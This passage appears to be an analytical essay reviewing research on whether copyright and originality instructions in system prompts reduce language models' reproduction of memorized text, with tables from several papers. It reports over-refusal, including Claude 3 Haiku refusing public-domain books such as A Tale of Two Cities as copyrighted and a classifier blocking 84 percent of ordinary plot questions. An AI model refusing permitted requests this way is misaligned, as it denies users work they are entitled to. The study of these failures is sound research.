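Applying the formula to the 2024 test shows how easily the maximum could have fallen by chance. The table of longest copies contains two strings of more than 1,000 characters, both from tasks that the researchers kept. If these were the only two in the roughly 12,000 answers to those tasks, a second run with no system prompt would have about a 14 percent chance of producing no copy that long, which would lower the maximum. With five such copies, the chance would be below 1 percent. The instruction probably did shorten the longest copies, but this comparison alone can't confirm that.

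Aerni and colleagues report that the assistant prompt also shortened the longest copies, even though it didn't change how often long matches occurred. Chance would explain this result, which is another reason for caution.

### From a test to a million answers

Even if a model rarely copies in a test, it can produce many copies once deployed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that developers typically evaluate a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. The worst of 100 queries will be somewhere near the 99th percentile of risk, and the worst of 10,000 near the 99.99th, so a small test is likely to miss the riskiest queries a deployed model receives.

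Suppose 0.01 percent of answers contain a copied string of 1,000 characters, and an instruction halves this rate. The table shows the expected number of copies and the chance of seeing at least one.

| Answers | Copies without instruction | Chance of at least one | Copies with instruction | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.5 | 39% |
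| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | practically 100% | 50 | practically 100% |

In a million answers, the instruction prevents 50 of 100 copies. That reduction is worth adding two sentences of text, but the operator will still almost certainly distribute some copies. The instruction would have to cut the copying rate by a factor of about 144 to bring the chance of any copy in a million answers below one half.

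The table also shows why small tests are unreliable. A developer who tries 1,000 prompts without any instruction has a 90 percent chance of seeing no long copy and might conclude that there is no problem. To tell whether a halved rate was more than chance, a researcher would need roughly 300,000 answers with the instruction and as many without it, about 25 times as many as Aerni and colleagues collected under each system prompt.

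The rate of 0.01 percent is very uncertain, because it would amount to only five copies in 50,000 answers. If the researchers weighted it by task, as they did their averages, the two strings in the table of longest copies would be enough to produce it, because an answer from a task with few prompts counts for more than a story. A service that mainly writes tutorials should expect a higher rate, and one that writes fiction a lower rate.

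Sampling each prompt repeatedly gets more out of a small set of prompts. Barmina and colleagues generated ten outputs per prompt. For everyday sentences, 0.4 to 0.9 percent of the outputs contained a 50-token copy, but 3.3 to 7.2 percent of the prompts produced at least one such copy in ten attempts. The share of prompts is only slightly lower than it would be if every attempt at every prompt carried the same risk, so extra attempts were almost as useful as extra prompts for finding copies.

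Jones and colleagues forecast risks too rare to appear in a small test. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the unwanted output, then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a larger number of queries. In their tests on misuse, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. The same method could estimate how often an originality instruction would fail at scale, but a factor of ten is too imprecise to show whether the instruction had halved the rate of copying.

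### The quality of the answers

Aerni and colleagues did not grade the tutorials, essays and letters that the models wrote under the originality instruction, so it is unknown whether quality dropped when copying fell from 16 to 6 percent. It may well have. The instruction is impossible to follow literally, since almost any few words of ordinary English already appear somewhere on the web. A model that tried hard to comply might use strained wording, drop standard technical terms or change a line of code that needed to stay as it was.

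Quotations are a particular concern in the news articles. Asked about Hurricane Harvey, GPT-4 Turbo quoted a National Weather Service message word for word and attributed it correctly. Asked about the founding of OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a sentence from the company's announcement and attributed it to Elon Musk. The originality instruction discourages both kinds of quotation. Leaving the quotation out would remove useful material from the first article and an error from the second. If a model instead rewords the text inside the quotation marks, the overlap rate falls, but the article now contains a misquotation. The researchers checked several quotations by hand in the answers written without a system prompt, but they report no such check for those written under the instruction.

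## Refusing and rewording when protected text is forbidden

A model asked for a tutorial can choose its own words, so it can follow an originality instruction and still give the user what they asked for. But copyright instructions often apply when a user wants an exact text, such as the second verse of a recent song. A model that obeys the instruction then has to refuse, reword the verse or summarize it.

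### Refusal, rewording and summary

A close rewording keeps most of a passage's detail, while a summary keeps only the main facts or events. A novelist usually wouldn't object to a refusal or a short summary but could well object to a close rewording.

Copying scores don't reliably separate these outcomes. The table compares four possible outputs with a made-up sentence, written as if from a novel: "The ferry left at dawn with nine passengers, and by noon the fog had swallowed it whole." ROUGE-L recall is the share of the original's words that reappear in the same order.

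| Output | Kind | Longest copied run | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm sorry, but I can't reproduce that passage. | Refusal | 0 words | 0 |
| The boat set off at dawn with nine travelers, and by midday the mist had swallowed it entirely. | Rewording | 4 words | 0.65 |
| A ferry carrying nine people disappears in fog. | Summary | 1 word | 0.18 |
| Nobody in the village remembered who had built the bridge. | Unrelated text | 1 word | 0.12 |

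The overlap rate is zero for all four because none shares a 50-character string with the original. ROUGE-L distinguishes the rewording from the others, but it scores the summary nearly the same as a sentence from a model that has never seen the novel.

A model can copy little because it refuses requests or because it hasn't memorized the text, and researchers have to count refusals to know which. In *SHIELD*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked chat models for well-known books in the public domain, either by title or by supplying the first 50 words. The longest run of copied words averaged 3.4 for Claude 3 Haiku and 3.5 for Mistral 7B, a small open model. Yet Claude refused 75 percent of the requests and Mistral only 1 percent. Liu and colleagues conclude that Mistral had probably not memorized the texts.

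### Copyright rules in deployed assistants

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected copyright rules from the system prompts of three products from 2023 and 2024. The rule for Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, is a single sentence that bans replies violating copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. It doesn't tell the model what to do instead. The rule for GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, requires the model to decline requests for copyrighted content but allows it to write a relevant summary or perform a similar task.

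The system prompt for DBRX, Databricks' freely downloadable model, tells it not to provide lyrics, poems or news articles and to refer users to the web or a store instead. The prompt also states that the model's training data included no copyrighted books, lyrics, poems, video transcripts or news articles. That statement affects what the model says about itself but has no obvious bearing on whether it copies.

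Copilot's rule explicitly allows code, which it gives as an example of uncopyrightable content, but US law protects source code. A model could follow the rule exactly and still produce most of the longest copies that Aerni and colleagues found. Anthropic's 2026 rule for Claude Fable 5.1 is much stricter about lyrics than any of these rules.

### Text in the prompt and text in the weights

Wei and colleagues tested these three rules and three of their own on a benchmark called CoTaEval, which measures how well methods keep a model from reproducing texts on a blocklist, such as works whose owners have complained. Most of the tests used the 7- and 70-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023.

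The blocklist held 1,000 CNN news articles and 500 book excerpts. The researchers gave the model the opening of each text and compared its continuation with the original. They picked the texts that Llama 2 predicted best, because these were the most likely to be copied at length. The results therefore don't show how often a typical request leads to copying.

Wei and colleagues tested two settings. In the first, the prompt contained the full protected text as well as its opening. This imitates a chatbot that finds an article on the web and reads it before answering. In the second, they fine-tuned the 7B model on the news articles for three passes and then supplied only the opening, so the model could continue an article word for word only if it had memorized it.

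Only the second setting concerns training data, since in the first the model can simply read the article off the prompt.

The fine-tuning that made the model memorize text also lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 48.2 to 35.3 percent before the researchers applied any defense. The results for memorized text therefore come from a weaker model than developers would want to deploy, and it may also have become worse at following instructions.

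### What a win rate measures

Wei and colleagues scored each continuation on eight measures of similarity to the original. Two of these look for exact matches, five for near-copies, and one for similar meaning. They then combined all eight into a win rate, the probability that a method beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen text and measure:

win rate of A = average, over all rivals B, texts x and measures m, of 1[A's output for x is less similar than B's, by m]

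A method scores one win whether its output contains one fewer copied word than the rival's or 150 fewer, so a win rate of 60 percent doesn't mean that copying fell by 60 percent.

A method's win rate also depends on which methods it is compared with. MemFree, one of the rival methods, checks each new token against the blocklist and picks another if the token would complete a forbidden run of six words. In the main comparison on news, with the protected text in the prompt, MemFree had a win rate of 45.7 percent. The figure was 63.0 percent when Wei and colleagues changed only the rivals, comparing the same version of MemFree with an unprotected model and two weaker versions of MemFree. Readers can therefore safely compare win rates within a test but not between tests.

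This scoring also favors refusals. A refusal shares almost no words with a news article, so it scores better than a good summary on nearly every measure, including similarity of meaning.

### Results for Llama 2

The table gives win rates, in percent, when the protected text is in the prompt. The "random noise" method randomly alters the scores of the most likely tokens at each step.

| Test | No defense | Instruction | MemFree | Random noise |
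|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Llama 2 7B | 25.4 | 59.1 | 45.7 | 46.8 |
| News, Llama 2 70B | 15.9 | 28.4 | 62.8 | 68.9 |
| Books, Llama 2 7B | 23.8 | 43.5 | 51.2 | 57.4 |
| Books, Llama 2 70B | 18.2 | 26.3 | 60.9 | 73.0 |

In every row, the instruction did better than no defense. It was the best method for news with the 7B model, a result that Wei and colleagues emphasize, but it was the weakest defense in the other three rows. Random noise had high win rates because it badly degraded the output. On factual questions about the news articles, it cut the 7B model's score from 53.9 to 19.1.

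These figures are for the best of the six instructions, a single sentence from Bing Chat. Choosing the best instruction after the test makes the method look somewhat better than it would for a developer who wrote only one.

On memorized news, the only test relevant to training data, the instruction raised the win rate from 19.6 percent without a defense to 54.1 percent. It did better than MemFree, which had a win rate of 24.8 percent.

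Even so, some outputs remained very close to the original in both settings. Wei and colleagues show one success and one failure. Without the instruction, the fine-tuned model copied 123 consecutive words of a report about a baseball player's death in a car crash, but with it, the model apologized and refused. In the failure, the text was in the prompt, and the model copied 154 words of a report about a couple accused of spying for Cuba, giving the same output with and without the instruction.

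Wei and colleagues explain the failure by citing earlier research that found safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. A model that doesn't begin with a refusal will probably copy as if the instruction weren't there.

If so, a copyright instruction works differently from an originality instruction, which can remove a little copying from many answers. Suppose 100 requests would each produce a 150-word copy, and a copyright instruction makes the model refuse 60 of them. The average copied length falls from 150 words to 60, but the other 40 users still receive all 150 words, so the worst case is unchanged.

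### The loss of factual answers

A model that refuses to recite a news article should still be able to answer questions about it. Wei and colleagues tested this with 500 questions about the forbidden articles and 500 about other CNN articles. They scored the answers by F1, which combines the share of words in the model's answer that are correct with the share of words in the correct answer that the model supplied.

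| Defense (memorized news) | Win rate (%) | F1, forbidden articles | F1, other articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Copyright instruction | 54.1 | 33.4 | 33.0 |
| MemFree | 24.8 | 36.2 | 37.9 |
| R-CAD | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Unlearning (best of four) | 66.2 | 28.3 | 24.7 |

R-CAD looks up the matching text in the blocklist and lowers the probability of tokens that this text makes more likely. Unlearning trains the model further to forget the blocklisted text, and the version in the table teaches it to answer "I don't know".

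The instruction lowered the model's factual score by almost a fifth, well outside the margin of error. The drop was about the same for both groups of articles, as one would expect, because the instruction banned news articles in general and didn't identify the ones on the blocklist. F1 doesn't show whether the model refused more questions or gave worse answers.

When Wei and colleagues made sure that R-CAD found the right article every time, F1 fell to 5.7. Without that step, R-CAD appears not to lower F1, but only because the questions didn't trigger it. R-CAD also roughly halves the model's speed.

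With the article in the prompt, the instruction barely changed the accuracy of factual answers. F1 went from 53.9 to 54.3 for the 7B model and from 59.5 to 59.4 for the 70B model. Possibly a model handles the question as reading comprehension when the article is provided, but is more likely to handle it as a request to recite news when it has to answer from memory. That would be bad for ordinary chat use, where people ask about events and books without pasting in the source. The evidence for the loss is one test on one damaged 7B model, so I wouldn't put much weight on its size.

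### DBRX and Gemma 2

Wei and colleagues also tested DBRX on news with the article in the prompt. Bing Chat's instruction, which worked best for Llama 2, did not help DBRX, with a win rate of 27.0 percent against 28.2 percent for no instruction. DBRX's own instruction raised the win rate to 38.3 percent, but many outputs were still very close to the originals.

Roughly 38 percent of the comparisons were ties, most likely because DBRX often wrote the same continuation whichever instruction it received. This estimate comes from the three win rates, which add up to 93.5 percent. They would add up to 150 percent if every comparison among the three methods had a winner.

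For Google's open model Gemma 2 9B, the instruction raised the win rate on news only from 16.4 to 18.7 percent, while MemFree reached 71.8 percent. Google didn't train this model to use a system prompt, so the researchers had to put the instruction at the start of the user's message. They suggest this may explain the weak result.

### Copying of plots and characters

A model can copy a novel's plot and characters without copying any of its sentences. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) measured both this and literal copying. To test the latter, the researchers gave models 200 words from one of 16 copyrighted novels and checked whether the models' next 50 words closely matched the original (a ROUGE-L score above 0.8).

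To test for copied plots and characters, the researchers asked for an original story beginning with an event from a known novel. GPT-4 had used published study guides to list about twenty key events for each of 118 novels, and a smaller model checked which of these events appeared in the story. The researchers counted a story as copying the plot if it passed a threshold of five events. The threshold for characters was three names, excluding any already in the prompt.

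The instruction told models not to copy from copyrighted works "in any form". The table shows the percentage of outputs that counted as copies, without and with this instruction.

| Model | Literal | Plot | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.1 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.5 | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 2.4 → 2.6 | 4.0 → 4.7 | 10.3 → 11.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.5 → 11.0 | 6.9 → 5.9 | 15.6 → 15.0 |
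| Tulu 2 70B | 1.0 → 0.7 | 2.8 → 2.0 | 4.6 → 3.3 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the instruction made no significant difference. They state in their abstract that methods applied while the model is writing reduce literal copying, but their evidence for this is MemFree, which cut literal copying from 10.5 to 0.6 percent for Llama 3 70B. MemFree only blocks runs of words, so it had practically no effect on that model's copying of plots and characters.

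The first three models in the table are base models, so it isn't surprising that they ignored an instruction. Tulu 2 is the only one that developers had trained to follow instructions, and its rates fell by more than a quarter in all three columns. Literal copies fell from roughly 23 to 17, copied plots from 50 to 36, and copied casts from 82 to 58. The drop in literal copies could easily be chance. The drops in copied plots and casts are stronger evidence of a real effect, but the researchers used each opening in three prompts, so the outputs weren't independent.

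Training had a much larger effect than the instruction. Llama 3 70B Instruct, the assistant version of the base model in the table, copied literally in only 0.2 percent of cases, and it copied plot in 1.2 percent and characters in 4.2 percent. It also answered factual questions about the novels less well, with an F1 of 30.2 against the base model's 40.0. The instruction barely reduced factual recall in Llama 3 and Tulu 2, but it also did little to reduce copying in Llama 3.

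### Instructions beside other defenses

Researchers who propose a new defense often include a copyright instruction as one of the baselines. *SCOPE* (Zhang, Hu and Wan, 2025) does so on CoTaEval's news and book texts. Its method uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks down a model's internal activity into many features, to find the features that respond most strongly to copyrighted text. The method sets those features to zero while the model writes. The table gives average win rates in percent over three of the eight measures.

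| Test | No defense | Instruction | MemFree | R-CAD | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Gemma 2 9B | 12.9 | 25.3 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 71.7 |
| News, Llama 3 8B | 16.3 | 24.7 | 64.3 | 66.9 | 70.2 |
| Books, Gemma 2 9B | 6.8 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| Books, Llama 3 8B | 8.7 | 21.4 | 54.8 | 63.5 | 68.5 |

The instruction came last among these defenses in every row, though it always beat having none. It lowered F1 on factual questions about news by less than one point for both models. The F1 scores for Gemma 2 nearly match those that Wei and colleagues measured with the article in the prompt, so Zhang and colleagues probably put the article in the prompt too. If so, these results are also little evidence about memorized text.

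He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, did test memorized text, using passages from the same 16 novels as Chen and colleagues. Their method runs a large model that may have memorized protected books alongside a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the method chooses token probabilities as close as possible to the large model's while staying within a set distance of the small one's.

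The small model also provides a natural zero point for measuring copying, because any text has some wording in common with a novel by chance. If a similarity measure gives m_r for the large model alone, m_s for the small model and m for the large model with a defense, then

copying reduction = (m_r − m) / (m_r − m_s)

A reduction of 0 percent means the defense did nothing, and 100 percent means the large model copied no more than the small one. He et al. averaged the reduction over six measures and called an average of 75 percent or more high protection.

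The copyright instruction preserved the quality of the output but hardly reduced copying. The instruction never reached the 75 percent threshold in any of the six pairs of models, and with Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese open model, copying was slightly worse than with no defense. The six pairs contain only three different large models, so the instruction was effectively tested three times. Anchored Decoding reached the threshold in all six pairs. At that level of protection, with Llama 3.1 70B and the smaller of the two safe models, 53 percent of the factual claims in Anchored Decoding's biographies were correct, compared with 37 percent for both MemFree and R-CAD.

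All three large models were base models, so the result has the same weakness as most of Chen and colleagues' table. Across these studies, the instruction helped most with Llama 2 7B Chat and least with models that had no assistant training. That pattern makes sense if the instruction mainly triggers a learned tendency to refuse, which base models lack.

The instruction has practical advantages that these scores don't measure. MemFree and R-CAD need a copy of every text they protect, and SCOPE and Anchored Decoding need access to the model's internal activity or token probabilities. A company that rents a chat model from a developer often has none of these, but it can nearly always write a system prompt.

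### Refusing works that anyone may copy

A model that refuses to reproduce protected text should still recite text that is out of copyright, such as a poem from 1850. Liu and colleagues tested whether chat models make this distinction. They added no copyright instruction, so the results reflect the models' training and any safeguards added by the companies that run them. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, averaged over prompts that asked for a text by title and prompts that supplied its opening words.

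| Model | Copyrighted books | Public-domain books | Copyrighted lyrics | Public-domain poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75.0 | 75.0 | 87.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o | 49.0 | 2.0 | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.0 | 3.5 | 48.0 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.0 | 17.0 | 2.5 | 14.5 |

Claude 3 Haiku refused to reproduce public-domain books exactly as often as copyrighted ones. In one case, Claude declined to give the first 1,000 words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, calling it copyrighted material, although Dickens published the novel in 1859. GPT-4o was much better at telling the two apart. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused more of the public-domain texts than of the copyrighted ones.

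There is no single right answer for books that are still under copyright in some countries and in the public domain in others. Liu and colleagues included 20 such books. When users asked for these by title, GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 5 percent of the time and GPT-4o refused 80 percent of the time.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well judge copyright status better. But any copyright instruction that makes a model more willing to refuse will also cause more mistaken refusals unless the model knows which works are protected. The 1929 cutoff in Anthropic's rule for Claude Fable 5.1 gives the model a simple test, but by 2026 US copyright had also expired for works published in 1929 and 1930, so Claude would wrongly refuse to reproduce some of them.

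In Liu and colleagues' own defense, a separate program, rather than the model, determines whether a requested text is protected. It compares the request with a collection of copyrighted texts and searches the web for the copyright status of any match. The program adds guidance to the prompt only if the work is protected, with examples that show the model when to refuse and when to answer. The refusal rate for copyrighted books rose from 49 to 100 percent for GPT-4o and from 5 to 95 percent for Llama 3 8B, and a case study found no additional refusals of public-domain works. Users who deliberately try to extract a text can sometimes still get past a model's refusals.

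Detection can also fail by being too broad. *CopyShield* (Alshehyari, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three defenses, none of them an instruction, on a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to memorize five classic novels. One was a classifier that reads the model's internal activity before the model writes anything and substitutes a fixed refusal if it detects that the model is about to reproduce a book. Only 1 of 200 answers to questions about the plots resembled the novels too closely, but the classifier achieved this by blocking 84 percent of the questions. One blocked request was to describe Jonathan Harker's first meeting with Dracula. A student might ask this, and a short summary in the model's own words would be a good answer.

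A second defense trained the model to prefer refusing over copying, while still answering factual questions. It reduced literal copying from 26.3 to 0.2 percent of the reference text. However, 58 percent of the model's answers to factual questions degenerated into repetitive loops, compared with 10 to 14 percent for a Mistral model. The third defense lowered the probability of tokens that were likely under a small model trained on the novels. With this defense, the model almost never produced broken text, but it still reproduced 19 to 20 percent of the reference text.

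## Whether a model can tell that it is copying

Put as premises, the case for telling a model not to copy is short:

1. Nobody wants the copying, so the instruction doesn't conflict with the user's request.
2. A chat model follows rules that it is able to apply.
3. While writing, it can recognize that its words come from its training data.
4. It then chooses other words.

If all of these premises were true, a sentence or two in the system prompt would end almost all non-adversarial reproduction. The originality instruction that Aerni and colleagues tested only reduced it, and some copies of several hundred characters remained. At least one premise must be wrong, or true only some of the time. The most doubtful premise is that a model can tell when it is copying, but the others have exceptions too.

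### Copying that somebody wants

The person who asked for an Nginx tutorial didn't want a particular page, but someone who asks for the Gettysburg Address wants Lincoln's exact words. *ParaPO* gives the Gettysburg Address as an example of text that a model should reproduce verbatim on request, and points out that wanted quotations and unwanted copies depend on the same memorized text. An instruction that makes memorized text less likely will therefore tend to suppress both, unless the model takes the user's purpose into account.

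Sometimes an answer needs both quoted and new text. A speech for an anniversary at Gettysburg might quote a line of Lincoln's, but the speaker expects the rest to be new. A strict reading of "don't reproduce existing text" rules out the quotation.

### A rule that the model cannot check

Chat models follow many rules well. Tulu 3 8B, an open chat model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, scores 78.2 on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can verify, such as a minimum number of words. A model can obey such a rule using only the prompt and the text it is writing, but it can't tell from these whether a sentence already exists somewhere else.

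The originality instruction requires text that no web search would match. A model with a search tool could draft an answer, search for its sentences and rewrite the ones that turned up. A model without one can only guess whether its answer meets the requirement.

The condition is also nearly impossible to meet. In *ParaPO*'s tests, between 92 and 98 percent of the five-word runs in Tulu's stories, poems and speeches already occurred in the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. If "a few words" means five, a model would have to avoid nearly everything it normally writes. At most, it can treat the instruction as a request for less usual wording, which it can follow without knowing whether it is copying.

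### A writer with a forgotten source

A novelist might read a short story at fifteen, forget it, and at forty write a paragraph that repeats its ending almost word for word, believing she invented it. If her editor had told her not to plagiarize, she would still leave the ending in, even if she sincerely meant to comply, because she doesn't know it is borrowed. The instruction would stop her from using a line of Shakespeare that she knows by heart. It might also make her so nervous that she rewrites everything that came to her easily, which would remove the borrowed ending along with several good sentences of her own.

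A language model may be unable to tell that it is copying, because its weights normally hold no label for where a passage came from. A model that drafts its answer before giving it can revise the draft, but it has no copy of its training texts to compare the draft with.

Research on whether models recognize their own writing bears indirectly on this question. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes three earlier studies with conflicting results. Panickssery and colleagues found that models have some ability to distinguish their own text from that of people and other models, and that fine-tuning can make them very good at it. Davidson and colleagues found no consistent self-recognition, since the models picked whichever answer seemed best. Laine and colleagues found that only some models performed clearly better than chance. The 2026 paper adds a possible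 mechanism, in which a model tells intended output from unintended output by checking whether the text fits its own earlier internal activity.

Such a check would catch words that a researcher had inserted into the model's answer, but probably not regurgitation. The model generated every word of the copied passage itself, just as the novelist wrote her own ending, and nothing in the passage clashes with what came before.

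Recognizing a book is also different from recognizing that text has been copied from it. Zhang, Seminck and Amsili (2024) examined the name cloze task, in which a model fills in a name missing from a passage of a book, and warn that a model may recognize the book without having memorized its text verbatim. The classifier that Alshehyari and colleagues tested seems to have made a related mistake. It blocked 84 percent of questions about the plots of novels, apparently because it reacted to familiar books even when the model would not have copied from them. A model that judged its own output this way would be too cautious about *Dracula* and would have no warning when it copied an example program whose source has no title.

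### High probability as a warning sign

The probability a model assigns to the words is a more promising sign that it is copying. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Mark Lemley, a law professor, and A. Feder Cooper, a computer scientist, compare a memorized passage to a die weighted so that 95 percent of rolls land on 3.

For fiction, this signal is very strong. Lemley and Cooper report tests on books that a model can't have memorized, such as sequels published after its training. The probability of producing the exact text ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. If those passages were 50 tokens long, the length used elsewhere in the same research, the average probability per token was roughly 0.3 to 0.5. For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B has a probability above 95 percent for every 50-token stretch, or about 0.999 per token. A model with access to its own probabilities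 would rarely confuse memorized text with text it hasn't memorized.

It is less clear whether a model can use this information. The sampling step adds only the chosen token to the text, not its probability. Later steps can still draw on the internal activity that produced the probability, so the information isn't lost. But ordinary training doesn't teach a model to treat it as a reason to write something different. If anything, it does the opposite, since it trains the model to make each next word of the training text as probable as possible.

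Outside fiction, high probability is a poor guide to whether a model is copying. The list of the fifty US states and the function calls that start a web server are both highly predictable, and a model that avoided every predictable string would get them wrong.

### Leaving a memorized passage

Suppose a model did have some tendency to avoid copied words when instructed to. It would still have to overcome the high probability of the next memorized word, and a simple calculation shows how much that matters. The odds of a token are p / (1 − p), where p is its probability. If an instruction divides the odds of every copied token by three, the new probability is

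p′ = p / (p + 3(1 − p))

The table applies this to three invented strings. The probability in the last row is about what Lemley and Cooper report for *Harry Potter*.

| String | Probability per token | Whole string, no instruction | Whole string, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase of 10 tokens | 0.7 | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Memorized passage of 50 tokens | 0.99 | 61% | 22% |
| Very well memorized passage of 50 tokens | 0.999 | 95% | 86% |

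The same push makes the stock phrase about 110 times rarer and hardly affects the best-memorized passage. Real instructions may not act so evenly, but the result resembles what Aerni and colleagues found. The calculation doesn't assume that the model can distinguish memorized text from other text, so a drop in average copying is not evidence that it can.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

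Better evidence comes from *ParaPO* (Paraphrase Preference Optimization), which trains a model to make memorized text less probable rather than instructing it to notice such text.

To find memorized text, they drew a million random documents from Pile-CC, a filtered collection of web pages. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of each and had it generate the next 32. They used ROUGE-L to rank the documents by how closely the output matched the real continuation, and kept the top 16,000 segments of 96 tokens. They built a separate set for each model because different models memorize different pages.

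A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, paraphrased each segment at about the same length. In a hospital's recruitment text, "teaching, discovery and patient care" became "education, innovation, and healthcare".

The researchers then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a standard method for teaching a model to prefer one text over another. For an original segment x and its paraphrase y, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

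ℓ(x, y) = −log σ( β log [π_θ(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log [π_θ(x) / π_ref(x)] )

π_θ is the probability under the model being trained, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly a change in the probabilities affects the loss.

At the start, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training makes the paraphrase e⁵ (about 150) times more probable and the original e⁵ times less probable, the expression inside σ becomes 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, so it also falls if both texts become less probable, provided that the original's probability falls by a larger factor.

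In a second version, the researchers put one of two system prompts, "Copying: Yes" or "Copying: No", chosen at random, before each pair. They trained the model to prefer the original under "Copying: Yes" and the paraphrase under "Copying: No". They also trained a variant in which half of the data was ordinary preference pairs about answer quality, to keep the model useful for other tasks.

### The plain instruction on Tulu

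As a baseline, the researchers gave Tulu 3 8B the originality instruction without any extra training and ran four tests of copying. For the web and book tests, they prompted the model with the opening of an existing text and measured the extraction ratio. For the creative test, they asked for stories, poems and speeches and measured the 11-gram overlap with the Pile. For the quotation test, they gave the title and author of a public-domain poem or book, asked for the poem or the beginning of the book, and counted how often the model got it nearly right. Lower scores are better on every test except quotation.

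The table also includes three measures of general ability: an average score on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning; the IFEval score; and the AlpacaEval 2 score, for which a language model judges the quality of answers to everyday requests.

| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Web | Books | Creative | Quotations | Knowledge and reasoning | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
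| Originality instruction | 16.0 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 17.3 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 32.8 |
| ParaPO without system prompts | 15.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 70.9 | 74.3 | 32.6 |
| "Copying: No" | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 5.2 |
| "Copying: No", mixed data | 7.6 | 0.6 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 23.9 |
| "Copying: Yes", mixed data | 16.1 | 0.4 | 8.6 | 27.5 | 72.7 | 76.2 | 34.8 |

The instruction reduced copying of web text by a fifth (the paper's running text gives the score as 16.09 instead of 16.0). The change for books was tiny, amounting to one excerpt if the researchers used all 500 in the collection they borrowed from Wei and colleagues.

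In creative writing, the closest of these tests to an ordinary request, the score fell by only 3 percent. The instruction had its largest effect on copying that users had explicitly asked for, reducing the model's recall of quotations by 38 percent.

This makes sense if the model can't recognize copying as it writes. A request for a named poem shows in advance that the answer will be an existing text, so the model can apply the rule before it starts writing. The opening of a web page is a weaker hint of the same kind. A request for a new story contains no such hint, so the model would have to notice the copying as it happened. Other explanations are possible, since the researchers don't report how often the model refused to quote, how often it reworded the text and how often it made mistakes.

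The general-ability scores are identical with and without the instruction in all three columns. If the researchers had repeated the tests, an instruction to be completely original should have changed at least some answers, and even a small change would probably have shifted a score by a tenth of a point. The paper never states that they repeated the tests, so they most likely carried the numbers over from the row above. If so, the table does not show that the instruction left the model's general ability intact.

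### The trained prompts

With training on mixed data, "Copying: No" was far more effective than the plain instruction, reducing the web score by 62 percent and the creative score by 28 percent. It was also better targeted, since the percentage drop in quotation recall was a little more than twice the drop in creative copying, compared with about eleven times under the plain instruction (a rough figure, since a change of 0.3 points may be noise).

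The abstract states that the method preserves the recall of quotations while reducing unintentional copying. Both results are real, but they come from different settings. With "Copying: Yes", the quotation score was 27.5, but creative copying was practically the same as in the original Tulu. The reduction in copying came with "Copying: No", where quotation recall was only 10.5, lower than with the plain instruction. An operator can therefore use the prompt to get accurate quotations or less copying, but not both in the same answer, and neither setting is right for the Gettysburg speech.

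A low quotation score under "Copying: No" isn't exactly a failure, because the model is obeying a prompt that forbids copying even when the user has requested a quotation. An instruction could make an exception, for example by allowing attributed quotations on request and requiring new wording everywhere else, but the researchers did not test this.

Stronger suppression also lowered the AlpacaEval score. "Copying: No" with mixed data reduced it from 32.8 to 23.9. Without the mixed data, "Copying: No" almost eliminated copying, but the model scored 5.2.

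The researchers didn't try "Copying: No" on the original Tulu, and they didn't give the trained model an instruction in ordinary language, so it is unclear whether the training taught the model what "don't copy" means in general or only how to react to one fixed string.

### What the training taught

The researchers conclude that a model can internally distinguish memorized text from a paraphrase. Their evidence is clearest in the experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tulu.

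| Further training of Llama 3.1 8B | Web | Books | Creative | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning the test books | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| Imitating paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on random segments | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized segments | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

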